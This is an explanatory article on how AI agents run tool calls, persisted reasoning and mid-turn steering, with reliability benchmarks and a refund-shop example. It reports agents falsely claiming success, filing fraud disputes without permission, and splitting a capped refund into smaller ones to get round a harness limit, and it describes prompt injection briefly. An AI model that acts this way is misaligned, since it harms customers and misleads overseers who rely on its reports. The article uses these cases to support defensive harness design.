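# Tool Calls, Carried-Over Reasoning and Mid-Turn Steering in AI Agents: Reliability and Human Control

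## How an AI agent works through a turn

An AI agent is a language model, a program that generates text in response to text, running in a loop. The model names a software tool and what to do with it. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which uses it to generate the next output. The loop continues until the model produces an answer instead of another tool request. The harness also keeps the history and enforces any permissions the developer has set. Developers use agents to write and test code, search the web, handle customer requests and operate other programs.

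An agent's reliability and a person's ability to direct it depend partly on the model and partly on features that developers switch on or build around it. Three of these features each change part of the loop an agent follows as it works through a turn. Tool calling lets the model request actions. Persisted reasoning lets the model see its reasoning from earlier turns. Mid-turn steering lets a person send new instructions while the agent is still working.

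### Ten late orders

Suppose an online shop sets up an agent for its customer service staff. An employee gives it a list of ten orders that arrived late and tells it to refund them and email the customers. The developer has given the agent three tools.

| Tool | What it does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | Returns an order's price, delivery dates and payment status | Only reads |
| `issue_refund` | Sends money back to the customer | Side effect: money moves |
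| `email_customer` | Sends the customer a message | Side effect: the customer has the email |

A side effect is a change that a tool call makes in the world. Running `issue_refund` twice may pay the customer twice, while repeating `lookup_order`, which changes nothing, only wastes a moment. Some side effects can't be undone. For example, nobody can take back an email once the customer has read it.

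The turn begins when the harness sends the model the employee's message, the shop's standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model first generates reasoning, which is text that works through the problem before any answer or action. Providers often hide this text from the developer. Here the reasoning might be a plan to look up each order before paying anything. The model then generates a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and its arguments, in this case `lookup_order` with order number 4417. The harness reads the call and queries the shop's database, which shows that the order cost $38 and arrived six days late. It adds the call and the result to the history, with an identifier linking them, and sends the whole history back to the model. The model's next output may be a call to `issue_refund` for $38. The harness runs that call too and adds the payment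 system's reply to the history. The loop then continues with the email and the next order.

The turn ends when the model produces a message with no tool call in it, such as a report that all ten orders are now refunded. Control then returns to the employee. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and points out that the closing message is often not the main output. For a coding agent, the main output is the code it has changed. For the shop, it is ten payments and ten emails. The closing message is only the model's description of them, which the employee can check against the payment records. The closing message may also be a question, such as whether to refund an order that turns out to have arrived on time, in which case the turn ends before the task is finished.

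A step is one pass of the loop, in which the model produces output and any tools it called return their results. A turn is everything the agent does from receiving a user message to giving its final answer. A conversation is a series of turns that share a history. If the model makes one call at a time, looking up, refunding and sending an email about each of the ten orders takes thirty steps, plus one for the final answer. A model can also request several calls at once, so the same turn could take four steps, one each for the lookups, the refunds, the emails and the final answer. Bolin notes that a coding agent might make hundreds of calls in a single turn.

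The meaning of "turn" varies. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses it for a single pass of the loop in the documentation of its Agent SDK, a package for building agents on the same machinery as its coding agent Claude Code. The SDK's "maximum turns" setting therefore caps the number of steps. If a run reaches the cap before the model has finished, it ends with an error and no final response. With a cap of fifteen, an agent that makes one call per step and completes each order before starting the next would refund and email five customers, leave the other five untouched, and stop without telling the employee which customers it had handled.

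### Who runs the tool

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." A call to `issue_refund` is text, and no money moves until the harness passes the request to the payment system. OpenAI's guide to function calling, also called tool calling, describes the same sequence, in which the application receives the call, executes the code, and sends the output back in a second request.

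Ordinary code can therefore check or block an action after the model proposes it and before it runs. The shop's harness can check that an order is on the employee's list, refuse any refund above the purchase price, or hold every refund at an approval gate until a person agrees to it. These checks don't depend on how the model arrived at its request, so they still work if its reasoning was wrong.

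Anthropic's Agent SDK has a typical set of such controls. The developer lists the tools that may run without asking and the tools that may never run. Calls that match neither list go to a general permission setting or to a function that asks the user. The developer can also attach hooks, which are small pieces of code that inspect a call before it runs and can change or block it. After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. If the harness refuses a $300 refund, the model might get around the limit by proposing three refunds of $100, so a sensible rule limits the total refunded for an order as well as each payment.

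The SDK can run read-only tools at the same time, but it runs tools that modify something one after another to avoid conflicts. It treats a developer's custom tool as modifying unless the developer marks it read-only. In the shop, ten lookups could run together, while refunds would run one at a time. If the developer marked `issue_refund` as read-only by mistake, several refunds could run at once.

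Safeguards apply only to the tool calls that pass through them. Codex confines its own shell tool, which runs commands on the user's computer, to a sandbox with limited access to files and the network. Models can also use tools from MCP servers, which are outside services that follow an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. Bolin writes that the sandbox does not cover these tools and that they must enforce their own guardrails. Anthropic runs web searches, page fetches and some code on its own servers, sometimes in several rounds within one request, and the developer usually sees the calls after they have finished. The developer can leave such a tool switched off but normally can't refuse a particular search. That is tolerable for searches, but a shop has good reason to keep `issue_refund` in its own code, where it can refuse a refund before it is issued.

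### What the model receives at each step

The model retains nothing from one request to the next. Developers who use Anthropic's standard interface send the full conversation every time, according to Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude*, and Codex does the same with OpenAI's interface. So at step twenty, the agent has only the context that the harness includes in that request.

The context window limits how much text a model can process in one request. It is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and covers both input and output. The standing instructions, tool descriptions, user's messages, model's earlier output and every tool result all count toward the limit. In June 2023, OpenAI offered a model with a window of 16,000 tokens, which it equated to about 20 pages of text. Its GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, took up to a million tokens, or about 1,250 pages at the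 same rate. A long turn can still fill a window that size, because a single large file or a command with long output can use thousands of tokens.

When the history nears the limit, the harness compacts it, replacing it with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost. In the shop, the agent might lose the employee's request to ask before refunding anything over $200. Anthropic advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request. Compaction also doesn't affect a $200 limit written into the harness's own code. OpenAI added an experimental alternative in Codex for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model. The agent keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search the earlier windows (InfoQ, 2026).

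Resending the history also adds expense, because the total amount of text sent grows with the square of the number of steps. If every step adds one unit of text, thirty steps send 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 units. Providers reduce the expense with prompt caching, which reuses earlier computation for the opening part of a prompt that exactly matches a previous one. Editing an early message breaks the match from that point on. So when a Codex user changes the agent's permissions halfway through a conversation, the harness leaves the old message alone and appends a new one with the new rules. The model then has both versions in its context and has to follow the later one. *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes a similar feature that Anthropic offers developers for the same reason.

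Every message in the history has a role, a label for its source. System messages hold the standing instructions, and OpenAI has a separate developer role for instructions from the application's developer. User messages come from the person, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from the programs the harness ran. The application, not the model, assigns the role, as OpenAI (2024) specified in an early version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

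Roles also determine which instruction should take priority. OpenAI's harmony message format ranks them, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant, tool. If the shop's system message caps refunds at $200 and the employee asks for $250, the model should keep to the cap. If the notes on an order contain the words "refund this customer double", those words arrive in a tool result and so have the lowest rank. OpenAI instructs its models to put higher-authority instructions first, but a model can fail to do so. For instance, it may treat text in a tool result as a command, a failure known as prompt injection. If the harness checks the refund amount, that check does not depend on the model following the ranking.

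Messages with the user role aren't always typed by a person. Anthropic's interface returns tool results in marked blocks inside a user message, and Codex uses the user role to give the model its working directory. A harness that needs to identify what the employee asked for has to track that separately.

### When the features reached developers

OpenAI made tool calling available to developers on 13 June 2023. Its announcement, *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), advised them to ask the user for confirmation before an application sent an email or made a purchase. In May 2025, *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025) announced that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini could keep their reasoning from one tool call to the next. The model still would not receive reasoning from older turns, even if the application sent it, according to OpenAI guidance that a developer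 quotes in *Responses API Context Management*, a thread on the company's developer forum. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates the setting for persisting reasoning across turns to the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September, when Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that developers would get access within days. About a week later, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* listed the model as available through the API, the interface that other software uses to reach it. The additions listed in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* include mid-turn steering and background tool calls, which let the model keep working before the result arrives. The application still executes the tool in a background call, as it did for tool calls in 2023.

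### Reliability and control

Reliability is whether the agent does the task correctly every time. Control is whether a person can see what it is doing, redirect it and stop it. An agent can be reliable without anyone controlling it, for example if it refunds the right ten orders on every run but works out of sight and has no stop button. It can also be easy to control but unreliable, if it shows each call and waits for approval before each payment but proposes the wrong amount one time in five.

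Reliability and control also need different tests. Reliability is how often the agent gets things right, and it falls quickly as turns get longer. If each of the thirty calls in the refund task has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all thirty are right is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. At 99.9% per call, it is about 97%. Real errors are rarely independent, since one misreading of the list can spoil all ten refunds, but this is why an agent that almost never errs on a single call can still get a long job wrong fairly often. To test control, someone has to intervene, either by sending a correction after the fourth refund to see whether the fifth changes, or by pressing stop to see whether a payment already under way goes through.

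Control can make up for poor reliability. An employee who has to approve every refund will catch wrong amounts if they read each request, but they will be interrupted ten times. A feature can also improve one and weaken the other. Persisted reasoning may save the agent from working out the refund rules again in a later turn, but Codex, for example, receives the full reasoning only in encrypted form, with a short summary that people can read. Background calls let the agent draft emails while a refund is still processing, but an employee who then stops the agent has to find out which refunds are already on their way.

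## Choosing a tool and filling in its arguments

The harness tells the model about each tool by sending a definition that the developer has written. According to OpenAI's guide to function calling, a definition has a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and a schema. The schema lists the tool's arguments and the form each one must take, in a standard notation called JSON Schema. The shop's definition of `issue_refund` might look like this:

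```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund a late order. Look up the order first.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Order number, e.g. 4417"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "Refund in US dollars"},
      "reason": {"type": "string", "enum": ["late", "damaged", "lost"]}
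    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The `enum` entry allows only three reasons. The lines below it make all three arguments required and forbid any others. OpenAI places the definitions in the system message, and the developer pays for them as input. When the model calls the tool, it outputs the name `issue_refund` and arguments such as order 4417, $38 and "late".

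The model chooses between tools by their names and descriptions, so vague wording leads to wrong choices. OpenAI suggests asking whether an intern could use the function correctly given only its definition. An intern at the shop might ask whether `amount` includes the delivery charge, so the answer belongs in the description.

### Strict mode

A language model generates its output one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one. Before each pick, constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break a set of rules. Once the output has reached `"reason":`, for example, only tokens that lead to "late", "damaged" or "lost" remain. After `"amount":`, a digit can follow but a letter can't. OpenAI's strict mode enforces a tool's schema this way, and the company recommends always turning it on. Without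 it, the model usually follows the schema but isn't guaranteed to.

Strict mode supports only part of JSON Schema, and the schema must make every argument compulsory and forbid extra ones. To make an argument optional, a developer has to let the model fill it with `null`, the JSON value for "nothing". If the developer doesn't specify whether to use strict mode, OpenAI's Responses API tries to convert the schema to strict form and falls back to best effort when it can't.

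A call that fits the schema can still be wrong. If the model outputs order 4471 instead of 4417, the order number is still a string, and it may even belong to a real customer. A refund of $380 instead of $38 is also a valid number. When an argument is required and the model doesn't have the information, it has to put something in the field to make the call.

In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) describe a user asking Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to set up two-factor authentication without giving a phone number. The model decided in its reasoning to ask for the number, but then called the tool with "+1234567890". Across their tests with a missing value, 95% of responses included reasoning that noted the gap, but only 65% asked the user about it. When nothing was missing, the model picked the right function 97–98% of the time.

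Developers can reduce these errors by giving the model fewer arguments to fill. OpenAI advises them not to make the model supply values their code already has. If the employee has order 4417 open on the screen, the tool can be `submit_refund()` with no arguments, and the harness adds the order number. For a list of ten orders, the developer could restrict `order_id` to those ten numbers with an `enum`. That would block refunds for any other order, but the model could still choose the wrong one of the ten.

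### How calls go wrong

| Failure | Example in the shop | What ordinary code can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The model sends an apology with `email_customer` when the customer is due a refund | Little, since the call is valid |
| Invented tool | It calls `refund_order`, which doesn't exist | Reject the unknown name |
| Invented argument | It adds `currency: "EUR"` | Rule it out with strict mode |
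| Wrong value | It refunds order 4471 instead of 4417 | Check the number against the list and the amount against the price |
| Needless call | It refunds an order that arrived on time | Check the delivery date |
| Missing call | It refunds nine of the ten orders | Compare the payments with the list at the end |
| False report | It tells the employee that it emailed a customer, but it made no such call | Compare the message with the log of calls |

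Models choose the wrong tool more often when the right one has an unfamiliar name. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,000 requests, each with one correct tool, and varied how that tool was presented. With the original definitions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, running without reasoning, chose a wrong or nonexistent tool 3.9% of the time. Renaming the correct tool, for example from `book_flight` to `trip_reservation`, raised the rate to 19.6%. Rewording its description instead raised the rate to 9.1%.

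To find out why, they removed the tool list and sampled six open models ten times on each request. On average, a model's most common tool name made up between 61% and 78% of its answers, so the models favoured certain names before seeing any definitions. They made more errors when the list conflicted with the name they preferred. A shop that calls its refund tool `order_credit_adjust` should therefore expect more mistakes than one that calls it `issue_refund`. The researchers also tried five published methods for reducing these errors. All five helped with the original definitions, but none lowered the average error rate across all six versions of the test.

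Arguments often refer to things that don't exist. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, an open coding agent, and confirmed 9,595 such errors in 120,801 calls, or about 8%. Wrong files and paths made up 43% of the errors, and missing Python modules and functions another 42%. Fewer than 13% broke a tool's schema, so strict mode would not have prevented most of the errors. When an agent recovered from an error, it typically took three steps and 22,400 tokens.

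The same researchers built a checker that compares each proposed call with the actual files before the call runs. It uses no language model and takes about 1.5 milliseconds. On 2,508 calls that experts had labelled, 94% of its warnings were correct, and, judging from its overall score, it caught about 72% of the bad calls. In a trial on 79 tasks, it cut running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8% without reducing the number of tasks solved. The shop's harness could similarly check that an order exists and arrived late before paying a refund.

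A model can make needless calls by doing more than the user requested. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, a report on tests by a company that makes customer-service agents, describes models that handled a card replacement correctly and then filed a fraud dispute without the customer's permission. Schema checks don't catch the extra call, because it is valid. A developer can remove the dispute tool from the list for that task or require approval before the harness runs it.

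False reports of success are also common. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) compared two models operating a computer on 309 tasks. One wrongly claimed success at the end of 67 tasks, and the other at the end of 102.

### Large tool sets and tool search

OpenAI's soft suggestion is to make fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn. More definitions use up more of the context window and give the model more similar tools to confuse. When Qi and colleagues added tools with similar names but different purposes, such as `book_flight_insurance` next to `book_flight`, GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of wrong choices rose from 3.9% to 13.6%. The shop would have the same problem if it added `issue_store_credit` and `issue_replacement` to its list.

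Tool search keeps most tool definitions out of the context until the model needs them. The developer marks some tools as deferred and can group them under headings such as billing or shipping, each with a short description. When the model searches for a tool, tool search adds the matching definitions to its context, and the model then calls one of those tools as usual. OpenAI supports this in GPT-5.4 and later models.

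The search adds a step and another way to fail. If it returns `issue_store_credit` but not `issue_refund`, the model may give the customer credit or tell the employee that it can't issue refunds. It makes sense to load tools that nearly every task needs, such as `lookup_order`, from the start. OpenAI recommends deferring large or rarely used parts of a tool set.

Developers can also shorten the rest of the prompt. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 reports that in a sample of the company's internal coding-agent tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut total tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. OpenAI warns that results will vary by workload and that the ranges are directional. The figures are for leaner prompts as a whole, so they don't show how much of the gain came from simpler tool descriptions. OpenAI advises removing one group of instructions, examples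 or tools at a time and rerunning the same tests, which would show which parts mattered.

### Long tasks and repeated attempts

If an agent gets each call right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes the thirty-call refund task without an error about 74% of the time, and a 50-call task about 60% of the time. To complete the 50-call task without an error 90% of the time, it would need to get 99.79% of calls right, or make about one error in 475 calls.

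Errors cluster in practice, which makes such estimates too pessimistic for some runs and too optimistic for others. The SWE-agent runs averaged about 27 calls with an error rate of 8%. If the errors had been independent, about 10% of runs of that length would have had none, but 56% had none and the rest had about five each. An error doesn't always ruin the task, as 32% of the successful runs contained at least one. A call to a missing file returns an error message that the model can use to correct itself. But if the agent refunds $380 to a customer who should get $38, the payment system reports success, so the model gets no error message.

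Researchers test consistency by running an agent on the same task several times. They use two measures with confusingly similar names:

- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed.

If an agent makes *n* attempts and *c* of them succeed, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

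Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Suppose the agent tries the refund task eight times in a test copy of the shop's system and gets it right six times. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate for pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. Since only two attempts failed, any group of four includes a success, so the estimate for pass@4 is 100%. A benchmark averages these estimates over its tasks.

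The same agent can therefore score 21% or 100%, depending on the measure. pass@k is useful when someone can pick out a good attempt, for example by running tests on several versions of a program. For refunds, pass^k is more useful, because every attempt pays out money.

### What the benchmarks measure

Sierra released τ-bench in June 2024 to test whether agents could complete customer-service tasks consistently. A simulated customer makes a request, and the agent has to resolve it using the company's tools while following its policies. Agents based on models such as GPT-4 completed fewer than half the tasks, and only about 25% when they had to get the same task right eight times.

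Leading models now routinely exceed 80% on single attempts at the older airline, retail and telecom tasks. Some of the remaining failures came from errors in the benchmark. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. On *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps the other 26, the top-ranked agent scores 83.1% accuracy. HAL scores consistency separately, and one agent with 32.1% accuracy has a higher consistency score (0.76) than another with 78.5% (0.72), because an agent can be consistent by failing the same way each time.

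The current version, τ³-bench, came out in March 2026 with a harder set of tasks called τ-Banking. The agent has to search 698 documents about a fictional bank's products and procedures, and some of the tools it needs appear only in those documents. A task takes an average of 9.5 tool calls and as many as 33. The score depends on whether the agent leaves the bank's database in the right state. At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* reports that success reached only 40% when the researchers gave the agent exactly the documents it needed, so finding the right information was only part of the difficulty.

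A few months later, GPT-5.5 reached 37.4% on a single attempt and 20.6% on pass^4. If the model had a 37.4% chance of solving each task, pass^4 would be only about 2%. The actual figure is much higher because the model solves some tasks almost every time and others rarely or never. A developer could find out which kinds of request an agent handles reliably and send the rest to a person.

At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, runs the benchmark itself, so differences from Sierra's figures may be partly due to the set-up. The best models still fail about half of the tasks.

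The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, now in its fourth version, includes multi-turn tasks in which a needed function or argument is missing. Lu and colleagues tested small open models on these tasks in November 2026. Qwen3-8B got 50.3% of the ordinary tasks right but only 37.9% of those with missing arguments. A 14-billion-parameter model with extra training in tool use had the best overall score in their comparison, 55.5%.

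*MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests agents on tools from real MCP servers. Its 1,000 tasks cover 36 servers and 220 tools. The prompts don't name the tools, and most tasks require three to six calls across several servers. Unlike τ-bench, it grades the factual claims in the agent's final answer and gives partial credit. Top models passed just over half the tasks at launch, according to Scale Labs, which built the benchmark. CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* has since listed scores of 83.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 83.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, taken from the developers' own documents. Each developer used its own harness, so the small gap between the scores is weak evidence of which model is better.

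### Does better reasoning lead to more invented tools?

Models that reason before they act tend to complete more tasks. Sierra reports that text agents complete about 85% of the older τ-bench tasks with reasoning and 54% without. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning also makes models more likely to invent tools. They wrote requests for 296 tools and withheld the tool each request needed. In one version of the test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was to say that it couldn't help, and a second language model judged whether the tested model had done so.

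The researchers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of output that earn a high score, to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to use tools. They trained one copy to reason before each call and another to call tools directly.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Errors with no tool | Errors with an irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
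| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Training the model on mathematics problems without tools also increased its errors. In a separate test, turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B raised its error rate from 4.1% to 5.4% when it had no tool and from 36.2% to 56.8% when it had an irrelevant one.

This is good evidence that training can improve a model's tool use while making it worse at declining to call a tool, at least in small models. It's weaker evidence that reasoning is the cause, since the copy that reasoned also learned the task much better. The prompt for reasoning models in the irrelevant-tool test also included an instruction to think and then "conduct function calling", which may have made them more likely to call a tool.

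Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the trained model. Telling it not to use tools it hadn't been given reduced the no-tool errors only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad answers cut them to 55.8%, but also lowered the score on tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. The researchers concluded that reducing these errors unavoidably makes a model less useful.

Lu and colleagues' results contradict that conclusion. They trained models on pairs of nearly identical situations, one where the model should call the tool and one where it should instead ask, look something up, decline or stop. Llama-3.1-8B's no-tool error rate fell from 72.6% to 15.7%, and its score on the Berkeley multi-turn tasks rose from 8.0% to 26.1%. Qwen3-8B improved less. Rewarding it only for completing tasks raised its no-tool error rate from 59.8% to 62.2%, while the full method lowered it to 56.1%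 and also gave a better Berkeley score.

Yin and colleagues measured a baseline no-tool error rate of about 5% for Qwen3-8B, while Lu and colleagues measured about 60% for the same model on the same benchmark. The results evidently depend on details of the set-up, so only comparisons within each study are informative.

Other experiments also suggest there is no simple link between reasoning and invention. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, the model that reasoned invented no tool names, while the model without reasoning invented 97, all in two tasks. The reasoning model also made fewer false claims of success. But these were different models, so reasoning may not explain the gap. *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests for false statements rather than tool calls, found that GPT-5.5's error rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% whether its reasoning was off or set to high.

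A developer can test for this problem by removing `issue_refund` from the tool list, asking the agent for a refund and counting how often it claims to have paid.

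## Tool calls that change things: errors, retries and duplicates

A correct call can still go wrong after the model makes it. The harness sends the refund request to the payment system over a network, and either the request or the reply can get lost. The agent's next step should depend on whether any money moved.

| Outcome | In the shop | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| The call failed before acting | The payment system rejects the refund because the shop's login has expired | Renew the login and try again |
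| It acted, then reported failure | The money moves, but the payment system returns a server error | Don't try again |
| It acted in part | A batch of ten refunds stops after the fourth | Send only the other six |
| The outcome is unknown | The harness gets no reply in time | Find out what happened, or retry in a way that can't pay twice |

The model receives only the reply, which may be the same in several of these cases. A timeout means only that the harness stopped waiting. The payment system may never have received the request, may have completed it, or may still be processing it.

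### How one refund becomes two

Suppose the agent has looked up order 4417 and found that the customer is due $38.

1. The model calls `issue_refund` for $38, and the harness passes the request to the payment system.
2. The payment system sends the customer $38, but its reply gets lost.
3. After 30 seconds, the harness stops waiting and returns a timeout error to the model.
4. The model calls `issue_refund` again with the same arguments.
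5. The payment system treats this as a new request, sends another $38 and reports success.
6. The model tells the employee that it has refunded the order.

The log shows one failed call and one successful call, which looks normal. Both calls fit the schema. A limit on the total refunded per order would block the second payment only if the harness counted the timed-out refund as possibly paid.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents make this kind of mistake. Li built six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets, and introduced twelve kinds of fault. The services logged every action they actually carried out, and Li used the logs to grade 25,930 runs with nine models. (The simulated billing service wouldn't refund the same charge twice, as some real ones won't, so the duplicates were of other actions, such as emails and posts.)

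When an action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they first checked whether it had succeeded. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%. When the service was still processing the original request, a check found nothing, and the strongest models created a duplicate in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 25%. A network can also deliver one request twice. The agent then gets an ordinary success message and has no reason to check, and this fault led to duplicates in 74% of runs.

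In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so the employee can't rely on the closing message to find double payments. These tests may understate the problem, because every task ended with an instruction to perform each action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% on requests that were still pending.

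### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if running it several times has the same effect as running it once. Marking an order as refunded is idempotent, but sending $38 isn't. An idempotency key is an identifier the caller attaches to a request so the service can recognise a repeat.

In the shop, the harness creates a key such as `refund-4417-a81f` and saves it before sending the refund request. The payment system moves the $38 and stores the key with the result. If the reply gets lost and the model calls `issue_refund` again, the harness attaches the saved key. The payment system finds the key and returns the original result without moving any more money. The harness can safely resend the request until it gets a reply, because the payment system issues only one refund per key.

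This works only if the service supports keys. In Li's main set-up, only billing and one social network supported them. When Li let every action that wasn't already idempotent accept a key and changed nothing else, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys on their own in 98% of runs.

Even so, the harness rather than the model should create the key. In the tests with keys available everywhere, agents resent a pending request with its original key 432 times and caused no duplicates. The duplicates came from 58 other retries. In 56 of these, the agent hadn't attached a key to the first attempt, and in the other two it made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

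A model can also choose the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave three GPT-5.6 models a timed-out request, the rules for a safe retry and the valid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in all 40 trials. When the prompt also listed an invalid "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the valid key in only 10 trials and the invalid one in 11, and left the rest unresolved. When the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string" instead, Luna used the valid one in 39. The other two models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The models ran without reasoning on only four software tasks, so the test doesn't show how common the error is in practice. A harness that attaches the key itself avoids this error.

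The harness also has to recognise a retry when the model rewords the arguments. Suppose the email about order 4417 times out, and the model words the apology differently when it retries. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a system that computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the arguments and the time period. If one word of the email changes, or the retry falls in the next time period, the key changes and the customer gets two emails.

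*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a tool that computes the key only from fields the developer selects and returns the earlier result for any match within 24 hours. If the shop selects only the order number, rewording other fields no longer changes the key. But if the employee approves a second refund on the same order within those 24 hours because an item was also damaged, the tool would return the first result and the customer wouldn't get the extra money.

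A safer design gives each intended action its own key. The harness could create ten refund keys and ten email keys when the employee submits the list, and use them even if the model changes the wording of its calls. If the model changes the amount from $38 to $35 on a retry, a payment system that follows Stripe's rules, as Li's did, will reject the request because the details don't match those first sent with the key. The harness should then report the mismatch to the employee rather than create a new key, which would allow a second payment.

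### Checking and waiting

If the service doesn't support idempotency keys, the agent can look up the payment before retrying. Li proved that this check can't rule out duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take.

Suppose the first refund request never reaches the payment system. To finish the task, the agent has to send a second one, say within ten minutes. Now suppose the first request did arrive but takes fifteen minutes to go through. For the first ten minutes, every lookup returns the same result as if the request had been lost, so the agent sends a second request and the customer gets $76. In general, if an agent always recovers from a lost request within time *T*, and lookups lag by time *λ*, it will create a duplicate whenever the original request takes longer than *T* + *λ*.

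When a service guarantees a maximum processing time, the harness can wait that long before checking. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds gave the right result in 99% of Li's runs, while waiting 60 seconds gave it in 43%. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs. A harness that attached keys reached 94%, and its runs averaged 1.5 simulated minutes.

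Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if it has a valid key or there is proof that the first request has ended without taking effect. Their scoring gives the following number of refunds after a timeout:

| What the agent does | First request never ran | First request is still pending | First request went through but isn't visible yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
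| Retries with no key or a new one | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reports the outcome as unknown | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A lookup that doesn't show pending requests can be worse than no lookup. In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated the action in 28–31% of runs when they could look it up, but in only 13% when they couldn't. Without a lookup, agents usually passed the problem to a simulated human operator. That operator always knew what had happened, but the shop's employee might not.

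### Retry limits and error messages

Client libraries, the packages that connect a program to a service, often resend failed requests automatically. When Li added up to three automatic retries, the share of runs that performed every action exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the library was repeating actions before the model saw any error. The shop should switch off automatic retries for `issue_refund` unless every attempt carries the same key. Even a single retry can pay the customer twice, so limiting retries wouldn't be enough. A limit is more useful for stopping an agent that keeps calling a broken tool.

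*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell when to retry, switch tools or give up. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks using 270 simulated tools. The researchers ran each task without failures and then with four kinds of failure. A tool returned either an error message or plausible-looking but wrong data, such as a negative stock count, and did so either once or every time. The table shows how often nine models recovered, on average, when the prompt warned them about tool failures and suggested ways to recover.

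| | Tool fails once | Tool fails every time |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong data, no error message | 28% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when nothing failed. When a tool returned wrong data once, the model completed about 6% of tasks without a warning and 28% with one. Larger models weren't much better at recovering. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in ordinary task completion but only 4.9 points in recovery.

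ToolMaze has a flaw that may have affected the scores. When a model makes several calls at once, the benchmark runs only the first but keeps them all in the history, according to *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026). The model can then treat calls that never ran as finished.

More informative tool results help agents recover from errors. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested four models on 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks, in which a tool returned wrong data without an error message. In half the runs, the harness attached a note to the faulty result, naming the problem and the tools that could fix it. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), the success rate was 10.9% without the notes and 28.1% with them. That paper also surveyed software that runs models or routes requests to them, and found none that adds such notes to failed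 results. Developers therefore have to write them into their own tools or harness.

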